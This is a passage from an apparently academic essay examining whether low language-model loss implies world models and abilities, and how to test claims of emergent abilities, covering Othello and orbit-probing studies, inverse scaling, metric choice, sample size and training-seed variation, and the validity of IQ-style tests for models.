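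Compressing observations does not always reveal their cause. Johannes Kepler summarised a planet's path as an ellipse, a compact description that predicts the planet's position very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipse from a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides. Someone who only wanted to predict one planet's position would have had little reason to look for Newton's law.

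The link is easier to test as three separate claims:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A model with low loss represents the process behind its data and uses that representation | The model predicts well, but its behaviour doesn't respect the rules of the process |
| Models with equal loss have equal abilities | Two models have the same loss but different scores |
| Ability never falls as loss falls | The better predictor does worse at a task |

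### Models of Othello, Manhattan and the planets

Nobody has a full description of the process that produces human text, so researchers test the first claim on small artificial worlds whose rules they know. The best-known test uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million random legal games. The model learned to predict the next move from only lists of moves such as "C4", without being given the board or the rules.

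The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games with that opening.

They then tested whether the network represented the board by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state of each square from the network's internal activity. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. If the two error rates had been similar, the experiment would have given no evidence that the network had learned to represent the board.

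A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activity until the probe read one square differently, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Measured against that board, the edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. This is good evidence that the network uses something like a board to choose its moves.

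Li and colleagues found evidence against linear representations, although Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite their study as evidence for them. Their linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity, each got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes succeed on the same trained network if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the right information in the wrong form. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

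The evidence from street maps is much less favourable. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan taxi journeys into lists of turns and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for new pairs of start and destination.

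The researchers then gave each model two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. When the researchers reconstructed the street plan that the model trained on random walks seemed to follow, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Detours also exposed the lack of a coherent map. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%.

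A simple game shows how a model can predict well with little knowledge. In a version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that gives every column the same probability ignores the board, yet on a grid with 1,000 rows its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players also choose at random among the open columns, this model has almost the lowest possible loss.

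Vafa and colleagues also prove that, in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that always correctly identifies which tokens can come next has fully recovered the rules. Gwern's claim about ideal prediction is correct for such worlds. But the Connect 4 model predicts almost ideally without representing anything about the board, so the claim doesn't extend to models that are only close to ideal.

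The training data seem to matter a great deal. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, scored 0.05 on the test with two routes to one place. A model of the same size trained on random walks scored 0.50 and coped far better with detours, though the random walks also supplied almost three times as many tokens, so variety may not explain the whole gap. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games passed the new tests, but one trained on championship games failed them, perhaps because expert play covers only a small part of what the rules allow.

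### Kepler without Newton

The third step of the compression argument is that a model can put its knowledge of the process to new uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 means the predictions account for all the variation). They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. If the model had been using Newton's laws to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples of forces to learn this task.

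The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends on one of the two masses, *m*₁, but not on the distance between the bodies. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

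They applied a similar test to Othello. After further training to draw the board, a model often drew it wrongly, but the board it drew still allowed the right set of legal moves. The model had apparently learned little more about the board than it needed to predict the next move. This is compatible with the earlier success at editing a network's internal representation of the board, because a network can use that representation to predict moves without relying on it when it learns another task. Among their Othello models, those that generalised more in line with the true board also did better at new tasks that depended on it. So there is some evidence that a good model of the process brings ability, but much less that a low loss guarantees such a model.

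Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with the planets. The original experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their own models continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

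They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the *R*² for the force was about 0.999. Two nearby positions are enough to calculate the next one with Newton's law, whereas fitting an ellipse works better with many.

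The model that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the force-based model, because a long history averages out noise. Choosing between them by their error would favor Kepler's description over Newton's. This counts against the idea that better predictors are always closer to the true mechanism. It doesn't refute the claim that prediction leads to compression, since an ellipse compresses an orbit very well. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with truly unfamiliar situations.

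Most of these experiments use finished models, so they don't show whether the representation improves as loss falls. Liu and colleagues come closer in a simpler experiment, with points moving along a sine wave. They measured how well a straight line through the network's internal space matched the true positions. The unexplained part shrank as the −1.15 power of the amount of data, so doubling the data removed about 55% of it, and it grew as the 1.33 power of the number of bins. When models with too little data began to overfit, their test loss and their internal map worsened together. The experiment covers only positions on a number line, but a curve like this one makes the compression hypothesis about as easy to refute as the power law for loss.

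### Equal loss, unequal ability

A network's loss might reliably indicate what it can do, even if it reveals little about what the network contains. Du, Zeng and colleagues give the best evidence for this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, recorded its loss and tested it on twelve sets of questions.

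Both loss and scores improve during training, so a strong correlation between them would be weak evidence for the link by itself. But the three models' scores also fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did equally well if their losses matched. Separate curves for the three sizes would have counted against the link. Another 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained from scratch, gave the same result.

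On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which are exam questions and math word problems in the two languages, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues treat this as emergence at a loss threshold, and report that the pattern remains under continuous metrics.

It isn't obvious that pre-training loss should predict exam scores. A model's loss on the correct answer to a question determines the probability it gives that answer, but pre-training loss averages over every token in the training text, and almost none of those tokens answer exam questions. Pre-training loss could easily have fallen without scores improving.

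Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published graphs for Meta's LLaMA models. Most of the points fell on one curve, but during roughly the first tenth of its training, the largest model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the original graphs may be the cause, but they couldn't check this without the models saved partway through training. Their main result holds only for a fixed body of text, tokenizer and architecture, so a loss of 2.2 on another laboratory's text could correspond to a quite different level of ability.

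Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models with the same loss but different abilities. They generated text from processes with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They then trained models to fill in missing words until their loss was close to that minimum, and measured how well each model's internal features worked for other tasks, such as classifying sentences. If models with equal loss had performed equally well on these tasks, that would have supported the link between loss and ability.

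Liu and colleagues found three ways that models with nearly the same loss can differ in their performance on other tasks. Models kept improving at those tasks after their loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. A training method designed to spoil the models' features made them worse at the tasks without raising the loss. Liu and colleagues also found that the better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, and proved that the usual training algorithm tends towards such regions.

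Liu and colleagues also considered a look-up table of the exact probability of every word in every context. It would have the lowest possible loss, but its outputs were less useful for other tasks than a trained network's features. A model of unlimited size can predict perfectly without compressing anything. Gwern relies on limited size to rule out such tables, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the training algorithm also affects which of many equally good predictors training produces.

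These findings are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who studied real language models that were all trained in the same way and whose loss was still well above any known floor. Loss can be a good gauge of ability among models trained with the same recipe even if it is a poor one for comparing models trained with different recipes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the floor on real text is currently impractical, so the largest gaps they found may not arise in commercial models.

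### When better predictors do worse

Loss can also fall while a particular ability gets worse. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports that eleven tasks won prizes after tests on models from several laboratories. Within each family, larger models generally have lower loss, so a single lasting decline in ability would contradict the claim that ability never falls as loss falls.

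In one task, the model had to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word specified in the instructions. Larger models gave the familiar ending more often than smaller ones did. The familiar ending is nearly always the right prediction in ordinary text. The larger models had learned more about how people write, and that knowledge interfered with following the instruction. Inverse scaling can therefore occur even if the compression hypothesis is true.

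Some of the declines soon reversed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on Google models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the compute of the largest models in the contest. As the models grew, performance got worse on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved on one. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task in which models had to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of whether it paid off.

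The reversals show that a decline over a few model sizes is a poor basis for predicting failure at larger ones. The claim that ability never falls is still false, because ability did fall for a while on those six tasks. A supporter could claim instead that ability always recovers eventually, but that is testable only if the supporter specifies the amount of compute by which performance should recover.

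### Predicting one loss from another

A laboratory that wants models to be good at mathematics or programming can also measure loss on text of that kind. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tested whether loss on one kind of text predicts loss on another. They trained models of various sizes on several datasets and found that the two losses usually follow a shifted power law:

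*L*₂ = *E*₂ + *K* · (*L*₁ − *E*₁)^*κ*

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the irreducible losses, and *K* and *κ* are fitted constants (*κ* here is unrelated to the exponent for compute). If *κ* is 1 and *K* is 0.5, for example, each fall of 0.10 in the first loss brings a fall of 0.05 in the second. If *κ* is above 1, the second loss gains less and less as the first approaches its floor. The curves held for models with 20 times the compute of those used to fit them. Had the larger models drifted away from the curves, the idea that progress on one text carries over predictably to another would have been in trouble.

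Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that such a curve depends mostly on the training data and the tokenizer. Changing the model size or training settings made little difference, as did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different type of network. This helps explain why Du and colleagues had to hold the text and tokenizer fixed, though it makes their restriction on architecture look less important. Two laboratories that train on different text can therefore reach the same loss on web pages but different losses on computer code.

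The most useful consequence for the scaling hypothesis is that adding compute to a fixed recipe should move a model along a curve that researchers can fit in advance, while changing the data can move it to another curve. But loss on mathematical text is an average over tokens, so one wrong digit in a long calculation adds very little to the loss even though it makes the answer wrong.

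## Testing a claim that an ability emerged

A model's arithmetic score can jump while its loss barely changes, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such jumps, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use one of them to illustrate the strong reading. But a jump on a graph can come from the scoring rule, too few test questions, wide gaps in scale between the models, or luck in a single training run. A tester has to check each of these before concluding that the ability itself jumped.

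### The original evidence

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, but in their graphs they looked for a narrower pattern, in which scores stay close to random guessing up to some amount of compute and then rise well above chance. Their eight main graphs cover five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

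One test combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models trained with fewer than 2 × 10²² operations score almost nothing on it, as do LaMDA models trained with fewer than 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer do no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ do much better.

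Four of the eight tasks come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Two of the researchers also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They counted 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improve smoothly and 45 on which no model beats guessing. The other 40 fit none of these groups. No type of task was clearly the most prone to emergence. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, even though GPT-3's arithmetic was one of the first examples anyone noticed.

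Wei and colleagues don't claim that an ability has a fixed threshold. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it used less compute than either. How a model is taught can matter far more. GPT-3 needed 3.1 × 10²³ operations before it could add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in its input. When other researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their working, doing so began to help with eight-digit addition at 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, a few thousand times less. Anyone who claims that addition emerges at a certain scale therefore has to specify the model family, the prompt and the training.

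A failure can also be specific to the model tested. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later did better than guessing with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) takes the two criteria in the strong reading, sharpness and unpredictability, from this literature. Wei and colleagues had inferred unpredictability from sharpness, reasoning that nobody can extrapolate from small models' scores if those models show no trace of an ability. The inference fails if the small models have a trace of the ability that the test missed.

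### The metric

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the model's expected score is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers with all ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

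A modest improvement in per-token accuracy raises the exact-match score from near zero to near perfect. The number of wrong tokens in the same answers falls steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this with the power law for loss. If the loss per token falls with the number of parameters *N* as (*c*/*N*)^*α*, the model gives the right token a probability of exp(−(*c*/*N*)^*α*). Its chance of getting *T* tokens right in a row is then exp(−*T*(*c*/*N*)^*α*). This formula assumes that errors are independent, which they admit isn't true of real answers, but it produces curves with the same shape as the published ones.

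Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. A jump under edit distance would have refuted their explanation for these tasks.

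For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mostly on published scores. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under just two: exact match and multiple choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics. If nearly every task used them, nearly every emergent ability would appear under them whatever its cause.

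A better test is to change the metric on the same task. LaMDA's performance jumped when measured by multiple choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right option, so lower is better.

They also created jumps on purpose. They trained a series of autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. A similar jump appeared in networks trained to classify handwritten characters when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a metric can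 make smooth improvement look like a jump. Finding out whether this happened with a particular language model requires rescoring that model's answers.

The Brier score is a doubtful choice for this purpose because it can improve without any gain in ability. A small model that performs at chance on a set of two-option questions, but always puts 99% on one of the options, would have an average Brier score of 0.49. A larger model that also performs at chance, but gives each option 50%, would improve the score to 0.25.

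Wei and colleagues found signs of this in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell for both the right and wrong options because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two loss curves separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. On such tasks, a smooth metric may improve because the probabilities are less extreme, so the jump in accuracy may be the better guide to ability.

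Wei and colleagues had also tried metrics that give partial credit. On three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the jump remained under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare the answer with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which BLEU and a version of ROUGE change sharply when the error rate per token changes a little. That weakens the evidence from two of the three metrics.

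Another reply is that people often want the whole answer to be right. A program with 98% of its tokens correct may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smooth alternative metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is what evaluators care about. They are right that the rise is sharp, but the objection is less convincing as an argument that it is unpredictable, because anyone who knows how accuracy per token grows can use the formula to estimate when the rise will happen.

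Schaeffer and colleagues write in their paper that some published cases of emergence appear to be mirages, but that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

The freedom to choose a metric helps sceptics as well as believers. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks and about 40 metrics, and researchers have tested about ten model families on it, which makes some 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put it at a million). A few of these will probably show a jump by chance. But a sceptic who may pick any metric after seeing the scores can make every jump disappear, because stretching the vertical axis in the right places turns any rising curve into a straight line. "Emergence is a mirage" would then be as unfalsifiable as the strong reading.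 Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers choose a varied set of metrics and preferably pre-register their predictions about them, which would restrain both sides.

### Too few trials

A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of failing all 100 of 100 trials, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. Even a success rate of almost 3% would produce 100 straight failures about one time in twenty. A tester needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the first model succeed at least once.

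When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even under exact match, so the small models could already do a little arithmetic. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

Hu and colleagues designed a method called PassUntil to measure such small abilities. The model answers the same question repeatedly, drawing each answer at random from its own probabilities, until it gets *r* answers right. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They set *r* at 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts, so they can detect success rates as low as around one in 100,000.

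Such small values of *r* bias the estimate upwards, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7% when *r* is 1 and 0.2% when *r* is 2. The bias affects comparisons between models less, because it raises all the estimates.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of the largest model. They made one forecast by extrapolating the average over all questions and another by extrapolating each question separately.

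| Test and training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming problems, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The headline result is the question-by-question forecast in the first row, which was off by 0.05%. The same method was off by 19% on the film task. The extrapolation is also short, because the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. Still, the film task is on Wei's list of emergent abilities, and neither forecast for it was wildly wrong.

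The forecasts rest on a law for task performance that resembles the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues. If PU is the success rate that PassUntil estimates, then

PU = exp(−*c* · *N*^(−*α*))

and log(−log PU) falls in a straight line as log *N* rises. Success under this law can look emergent although nothing unusual is happening. With *α* = 0.5, quadrupling the number of parameters halves −log PU. If one model succeeds 0.1% of the time, models with 4, 16 and 64 times as many parameters succeed 3%, 18% and 42% of the time.

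Hu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "accelerated emergence" for growth that is faster than the law. They plot *F*(*N*) = log(−log PU(*N*)) against log *N*. A straight line means that growth follows the law, and a convex curve means that growth is slowing relative to it. A concave curve, which falls more and more steeply, means that *α* increases with size, which is how they define accelerated emergence. This definition makes a claim of emergence refutable, because measurements at three or more sizes can show that the curve is straight or convex.

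Hu and colleagues applied the definition to eight tasks that require the model to continue an unusual pattern from a few examples. Five of the curves were strictly concave, while the other three lacked measurements for the smallest models because those models never succeeded. Each task had only 20 questions. Wei and colleagues had listed this group of tasks as smoothly improving and the film task as emergent, though the film task follows the ordinary law in Hu's experiment. The two studies used different models, but the reversal shows how much the classification depends on the definition, since a score can rise suddenly while following the ordinary law or accelerate relative to it without a visible jump.

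One popular explanation of emergence is that hard tasks require several steps of reasoning. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't produce acceleration if success on each step follows the ordinary law, because the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits, each able to solve the task, and that a faster-improving circuit takes over from a slower one. A curve based on two circuits fits the data well, but it has four adjustable numbers, while the ordinary law has two. Hu and colleagues call their own check of the idea superficial.

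PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing will soon pass by guessing. For these, the tester needs more questions instead. With four options, distinguishing a true accuracy of 26% from the 25% expected by guessing takes roughly 7,500 questions, if the difference must be twice the standard error. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues label as emergent has 32 questions.

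### Gaps between models

Even a perfect metric with unlimited questions gives only one point per model, and most of the original curves had few points.

| Family | Number of models | Compute of the largest model relative to the next |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 5 times |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 14 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 9 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 66 times |

Suppose a score stays at chance up to 10²² operations and then gains 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. The first three Chinchilla models would score at chance and the fourth 35 points above it, which would look like a sudden leap on a graph. With two more models, at 3 × 10²² and 10²³ operations, scoring about 10 and 20 points above chance, the graph would show a steady climb.

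"Beyond the Imitation Game", the paper that introduced BIG-Bench, measures emergence with a formula that does not account for this problem. The formula divides the range of a model family's scores by the square root of the median squared change in score between neighbouring models. Scores of 0%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 60% give an emergence score of 60, while an even climb from 0% to 60% over five models gives 4. Because the formula uses the order of the models but not the distance between them, leaving out models from the middle of a smooth curve can raise the result.

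GPT-3's three-digit addition illustrates the effect of correcting for both metric and spacing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for the three largest GPT-3 models. If an answer consists of three independent digits, the cube root of each score gives the accuracy per digit.

| Parameters | Training compute | Sums right | Implied accuracy per digit |
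|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80% | 93% |

The raw score gains about 7 points per doubling of compute between the first two models and 19 between the last two, so it seems to accelerate. Accuracy per digit gains 23 points per doubling over the first interval and 13 over the second. This calculation is crude, since GPT-3 doesn't split numbers neatly into digits and accuracy per digit has to level off before 100%. But accuracy per digit shows no sign of a jump, even though this is one of the most quoted examples of emergence.

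The rise in LaMDA's arithmetic score is harder to dismiss as a result of wide spacing between the models tested. Many smaller models scored close to zero, and the score then rose between two models whose compute differs by a factor of five. The larger of the two was also trained on more than twice as much text, so comparing only their sizes understates the difference between them.

### One training run per size

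Most scaling curves show a single training run at each size. The run's random seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text, so a different seed might have given a different score.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of successes and another of failures. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually.

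A gradual rise in the chance of learning a task can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose the chance that a training run learns the task is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes, and a laboratory trains one model of each size. It has a 71% chance of seeing one clean jump, with failures at every size below some point and successes at every size above it. The jump may come at the second, third or fourth size, depending on luck, so a laboratory that repeated the experiment might report a different threshold.

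All-or-nothing scoring does not explain this variation. Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters. They therefore disagree with those who expect a smooth metric to remove every jump, and also with the idea that an ability becomes available at the scale where a published curve starts to rise sharply. In their experiments, the successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses), well below the scale at which most runs succeeded.

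The evidence from larger models is less direct, because training a large model 200 times is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues started with two trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not relearned how to answer in multiple-choice form, and the other did at least as well as guessing. All the larger model's runs fell in the second group. Relearning a format can therefore depend on luck, but training from scratch might behave differently.

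Loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster across seeds, with no such split, so a forecast of that loss would not show whether a particular run had learned the format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied runs that did start from scratch. They examined copies of the public Pythia models saved during training, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. In one test the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. Others learned it at widely varying points in training, usually between one saved copy and the next. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size succeeded.

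Baherwani and colleagues also tested a possible cause of the ability. They inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first copy that could do the task into the copy before it. The earlier copy's probability of giving the right answer rose sharply, closing most of the gap between the two copies. They had picked the heads with the largest individual effect on the same question, which favoured this result, but the intervention could still have failed. It tests a claim about how parts of a network produce an ability, which is the kind of emergence claim that McClelland makes about minds.

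To control the difficulty, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, each time because the network had found the right inputs for another output bit. When the researchers nudged attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. But an abrupt change during one training run is compatible with gradual change across model sizes, because the average time to learn can shorten steadily as models grow.

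Because training runs vary randomly, an ability can be unpredictable in the sense that a forecaster may be able to say that 60% of runs at a certain size will learn a task, but not which ones. Researchers can test that forecast on small models by repeating the training. When a laboratory trains a frontier model only once, its success or failure is weak evidence about whether the 60% was right.

### What should count as emergence

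Krakauer and colleagues think most work on language models misuses the word "emergence". They cite *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with a sudden improvement. They argue that in complexity science, a property is emergent if it allows a new and much shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking any molecules. This definition does not require a sudden change.

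They list five signs of emergence and say that the term typically applies when at least some are present:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation;
- the system passes through a rapid change such as a phase transition;
- it uses compressed internal representations;
- it finds new basic elements for encoding regularities;
- what it learns from one task helps with others.

A benchmark score could at best be evidence for the second and fifth. For the others, a researcher has to look inside the network, as Li and colleagues did when they found a representation of the board in a model trained on Othello moves. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a claim of emergence must identify both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it. They add that trained systems get much of their structure from their data, so "learned" is often a better word than "emergent"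 for what these systems do.

This definition connects the word with something worth knowing about a network. But it requires only "at least some" of five conditions, so almost any network that compresses its data could qualify unless a researcher states beforehand which conditions must hold and how to measure them. Like McClelland's definition, it also has little bearing on the strong reading, since an ability that improves gradually could qualify and one that leaps suddenly on a benchmark might not.

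A sharp change can still be predictable. Water, for example, freezes abruptly at a known temperature. The loss threshold of about 2.2 that Du and colleagues reported might work the same way. If a laboratory can find the threshold using small models and predict from a loss curve when a larger model will cross it, the laboratory can forecast a sharp improvement. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues tried to forecast supposedly emergent abilities using public models. A successful forecast would rule out an ability as an example of the strong reading, however steep the improvement.

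A researcher can avoid arguing over the word "emergent" by separately testing whether an ability appears sharply and whether it is unpredictable from smaller models. The first claim might be that exact-match accuracy on 5,000 new problems will rise from below 10% to above 80% within a threefold increase in compute, in at least 15 of 20 training runs at each size. The second might be that accuracy predictions from a named extrapolation method, using only models with less than a tenth of that compute, will be off by more than 20 percentage points. If the first claim holds up and the second fails, the ability appeared sharply but predictably. A laboratory could then prepare for it, which it could not do for the jump that the strong reading describes.

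## Testing whether a score measures a cognitive ability

If a laboratory confirms over many training runs that accuracy on three-digit multiplication rises sharply at a certain scale, it has shown something about a score, but the scaling hypothesis is about cognitive ability. A score can rise because the answers leaked into the training text, because the model learned the format that the marking program expects, or because the testers switched to software that helps the model remember what it was doing. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think a more basic problem is that nobody has worked out what a test of machine cognition should measure.

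### What the ability is for

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin start with tests of people, which psychologists can build from the many kinds of reasoning that people use in ordinary life. Someone who does well on one test tends to do well on the others, and this strong correlation gives psychologists confidence that the tests measure the same underlying ability. Comparative psychologists similarly design tests around the niche to which an animal has adapted. For instance, a bird that hides seeds for the winter is a sensible subject for a test of spatial memory.

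A language model has no evolutionary past and no childhood, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that it has a niche. They argue that without one, nobody can say what its abilities are for or what would count as success. They call this a problem of ecological validity, the degree to which a test reflects what an ability is for in the tested system's own environment. They don't conclude that models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before the thermometer.

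Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the IQ score as one of their examples. Journalists had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3 with 100. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call such numbers effectively meaningless. They cite a 2024 analysis which found that the models' results did not correlate with human performance as one would expect if the test measured *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from people's scores.

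An IQ score is a rank among people. The test's designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so only about one person in 2,300 scores above 150. A model that scores 150 has given as many right answers as a person with that score. To infer that the model is equally intelligent, one has to assume that the questions draw on the same abilities in both. Many IQ tests include repeating strings of digits, because people have little working memory and this limits much of what they can do. A language model can copy thousands of digits from its input, but this doesn't show that it can plan a journey.

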